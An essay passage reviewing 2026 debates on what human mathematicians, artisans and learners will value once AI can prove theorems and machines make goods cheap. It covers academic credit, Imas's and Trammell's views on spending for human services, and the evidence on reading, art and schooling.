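He found that the same thing happens with any power. The differences of *n*th powers eventually settle at *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n* (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never came close to proving the theorem, but when he met difference sequences later in his education, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

Euler's proof had not spoiled the problem for Gowers, so a child could still learn a great deal from a problem that AI has solved. But it helped that Gowers didn't know about the proof and couldn't easily ask for one, whereas a child with an AI tutor would have to choose not to ask.

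Adults find it harder to keep working on a problem once they know the answer is available. Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without the group's insights, and he admits that one of the main motivations for the work has gone, though he is still interested in how people find proofs.

Other mathematicians find the reward in parts of the work that a machine's success doesn't affect. On Quanta's panel, Akshay Venkatesh compared mathematics to storytelling and thought the most enjoyable part was gaining an intuition, long before filling in the details. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that the hard part of one of his results was sensing that a theorem of that kind should exist and finding the concepts to express it, while the proof was straightforward. Ravi Vakil,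 the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the panel that it is exciting when a student answers a question for the first time, because the student has learned how to think.

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, considers the extreme case of a machine that proves theorems, explains them beautifully and asks deep new questions. He thinks people would still need human mathematicians, because the machine's answers alone would not give anyone understanding. He wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door.

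His conclusion holds only if people value human understanding enough to support it. Shalit (2026) remarks in *What's not new* that he had his own existential crisis decades ago, and that hardly anyone ever cared about a typical pure mathematician's work. This is somewhat reassuring, since people evidently pursued the subject without an audience. But most of them were paid, and universities may be less willing to pay mathematicians if machines supply the theorems.

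In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he fears for his job but thinks his colleagues confuse that fear with a concern about the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, not a stock of unsolved problems. A secure income for everyone would remove much of the fear about jobs, but it would do less for the young mathematicians Panidapu describes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. They took up the subject for fun and are now torn about continuing because it has become unfamiliar. If enough of them leave, professors will have no students to teach.

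### Credit for work a machine could do

Mathematicians disagree about what should now earn someone a job or a prize. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or seeing it in a new way, even if a person did the rest by hand. If a paper has ten components and this year's tools can reproduce six, the author gets credit for four. If next year's tools can reproduce nine, the same effort earns credit for one.

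Litt thinks it is unwise to reward whatever AI currently does badly, because the models improve much faster than universities change. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show why someone would think of an idea as well as why it works. This would bring the rewards closer to the medallists' goal. But Litt's imaginary machine also writes excellent explanations, so rewarding a different kind of text may only postpone the problem. A department that wanted to reward understanding itself would have to talk to people, as examiners do at a viva.

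Bessis thinks many mathematicians sincerely value teaching and exposition but still favor theorem-proving when they hire, and there are few large prizes for anything else. In MacIntyre's terms, jobs and prizes are external goods that institutions hand out to keep a practice going, and they always risk displacing the internal ones. If people no longer needed academic jobs to support themselves, competition for those jobs might matter less, but Fields Medals would remain just as scarce.

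Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, has chosen to think about his mathematical ideas without AI. In a statement that the University of Edinburgh quotes, he compares such ideas to children, who must grow over the years. Chess players made roughly the same choice, though chess has referees to enforce it.

### Whether people will pay for human work

Craft would be easier to sustain if people wanted to buy the results. Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that they will, and that a growing share of spending will go to the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, live performance and handmade goods.

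Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent. Machines made food cheap. People can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. Imas thinks human services have a high income elasticity, meaning that their share of spending rises with income.

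Suppose households buy only machine-made goods and human services. A household first spends £18,000 a year on machine-made basics, then splits the rest equally between extra machine-made goods and human services.

| Household's situation | Income | Left after basics | Spent on human services | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £20,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | 5% |
| Income doubles | £40,000 | £22,000 | £11,000 | 28% |
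| Income doubles again | £80,000 | £62,000 | £31,000 | 39% |

The share of income the household spends on human services rises almost eightfold, even though its tastes stay the same. Cheaper machines have a similar effect. If the basics cost £9,000 instead of £18,000, a household on £20,000 would have £11,000 left and could spend £5,500 of it, or 28 per cent of its income, on human services.

Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which estimated that such income effects account for over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors. Changes in relative prices explain most of the rest. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

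He expects demand for human work to be hard to satisfy because it is partly demand for relative goods. In an experiment with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value if there was only one copy, while AI-generated prints gained 21 per cent, apparently because people felt that the AI could always make another.

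The experiment measured only how much people value exclusivity, not whether they prefer human work in general. Buyers who want the only copy of a work can also support only a limited number of artists. A music lesson is different because the pupil has the teacher's full attention for an hour, no matter how many other teachers there are.

### Trammell's reply

Economists usually assume that if machines can do everything people do, and outnumber them, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell agrees with Imas that this doesn't necessarily follow, because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that a human has to provide them. But he doubts that growing richer will make people spend a larger share on such goods.

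In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell raised a historical objection. At any given time the rich spend more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods, and this seems to have been true since the Dark Ages. People have become vastly richer since then, so by Imas's reasoning they should now spend a great deal on human performers, but the share they spend on them is close to zero. Trammell attributes this to inventors continually coming up with new machine-made things to buy.

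The two-good example leaves this out. Suppose inventors add eight new machine-made luxuries, each as attractive as the old extras and the human services. The household on £80,000 now divides its spare £62,000 ten ways and spends £6,200 on human services, or 8 per cent of its income, which is a smaller share than when it was half as rich. AI would presumably speed up invention as well as cut costs, so the number of competing luxuries could grow quickly.

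Imas gives three answers in his essay, which discusses Trammell's earlier work. First, he claims only that spending on human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share of all income will rise or even hold steady. Second, he thinks artisans declined because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt, a constraint that abundance would remove. Third, performers are a small part of the relational sector, which by his count already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

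The second answer helps with shirts but not with new inventions. A rich household in 2026 could afford to hire a string quartet for the evening but streams a film instead. The 50 million jobs are also weaker evidence than they look, because people have had to hire human nurses and teachers when no machine could do the work. Nobody knows how many would pay extra for a person once a machine could do it. The number probably depends on the job. Many parents would want a person to look after a toddler, but fewer people would insist on one to explain a tax form.

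Trammell's argument about shares of spending seems stronger, but craft may not need a large share. In a very rich society, 1 per cent of spending could support many potters. Those who sold nothing could still make pots if they had a secure income.

### Whether free time creates interest

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, argues that most people probably would not make pots at all. *What Will We Do?* considers four common answers to its title question: art, contemplation, care for others, and games. It argues that all four wrongly assume people already have the ability and interest to do these things seriously and lack only the time.

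The essay's main figures on reading are correct. In National Endowment for the Arts surveys, the share of American adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61 per cent in 1992 to 48.5 per cent in 2022. Federal school surveys found that the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in 2023. The essay also gives two books a year as the median for people who read, but that figure appears to come from a YouGov poll for 2025, in which two was the median for all adults. About 40 per cent of them read none, so the median for readers was higher.

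The figures on art are harder to use. The endowment's 2022 survey supports the claim that just over half of adults make or perform some kind of art. The essay contrasts these adults with the 2 per cent who centre their lives on art, and attributes the difference to a lack of inner drive. But 2 per cent is close to the share of American workers whose main occupation is artistic. If that is where the number comes from, it reflects how many people can make a living from art, and is little guide to how many would devote themselves to it if they didn't need to earn.

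A survey of nearly 675,000 Brazilian university applicants has a similar weakness. Those who chose artistic careers were far more likely than others to cite personal taste and fulfilment, which the essay treats as evidence that artistic motivation is a fixed trait that some people lack. But art pays badly, so people who care about money will have applied for something else. The survey also covers only would-be professionals, so we can learn hardly anything from it about amateurs, such as singers in a village choir.

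As the essay argues, lack of time is a poor explanation for the decline in Americans' reading, since their working hours barely changed. Lack of early training doesn't explain it well either. The share of adults who read books fell from 54.6 per cent in 2012 to 48.5 per cent in 2022, while perhaps one adult in seven was replaced by a younger one. For that turnover to cause the whole fall, the newcomers would have to be more than 40 percentage points less likely to read than the people they replaced, which is hardly believable. Many people who had learned to enjoy books must have stopped reading them, most likely because something easier was always within reach.

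### What schooling could change

The essay's remedy is "formation", meaning learning a demanding activity within a community that has high standards and passes them on. It argues that this has to happen early, and reports that the attitudes people form by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much they read forty years later. That would be a strong correlation over such a long time, but it leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Families who raise keen readers may also pass on the schooling and quiet evenings that keep them reading.

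Better evidence comes from an experiment in Arkansas. When the Crystal Bridges art museum opened in 2011, more schools asked for free tours than it could take, so researchers chose among them by lottery. Jay Greene, Brian Kisida and Daniel Bowen surveyed almost 11,000 pupils and gave all of them, including those whose schools were still waiting, a coupon to visit with their families. Pupils who had been on a tour were about 18 per cent more likely to use it. One school trip can evidently awaken some interest in art, but the researchers followed the pupils for months, not decades, and going to a museum takes less effort than learning to paint.

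Adults seem able to take up new subjects too, even late in life. Britain's University of the Third Age, a network of local groups in which retired people teach each other subjects such as Latin and geology, has around 400,000 members. They get no qualification and have no career to advance. Many were well educated to begin with, so they are weak evidence that people who disliked school would take up study in retirement.

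One reader commented that the essay caricatured schools, which already run sports teams and after-school clubs and try to develop the whole child. The essay's author, who runs an organisation for Socratic dialogue in New Mexico, concedes that only 44 per cent of the state's middle and high school pupils read at grade level, and that nobody can discuss Plato without being able to read him. The author also sees no obvious way to find enough good mentors.

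The shortage may be manageable for group activities. If each of America's roughly 50 million public-school pupils joined one weekly group of 25, and each leader ran ten groups, the country would need 200,000 leaders, or one for every sixteen public-school teachers. A society with less paid work would also have more adults free to lead a choir or a pottery class. Individual teaching, which a violinist or an apprentice joiner needs, would take far more people, though AI tutors could do some of it.

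Motivation could be a bigger problem for schools than staffing. Many teenagers put up with algebra because they expect to need a qualification, and in a society without jobs they would not need one. Ultra-Orthodox boys in Israel study hard for years with no prospect of a salary from it, because everyone they know admires scholars. A secular school would have to find something that its pupils' friends and parents admired as much. Sports teams and school orchestras often motivate teenagers, perhaps because anyone who skips practice lets down the others, and because a recording could not replace the players at a concert.
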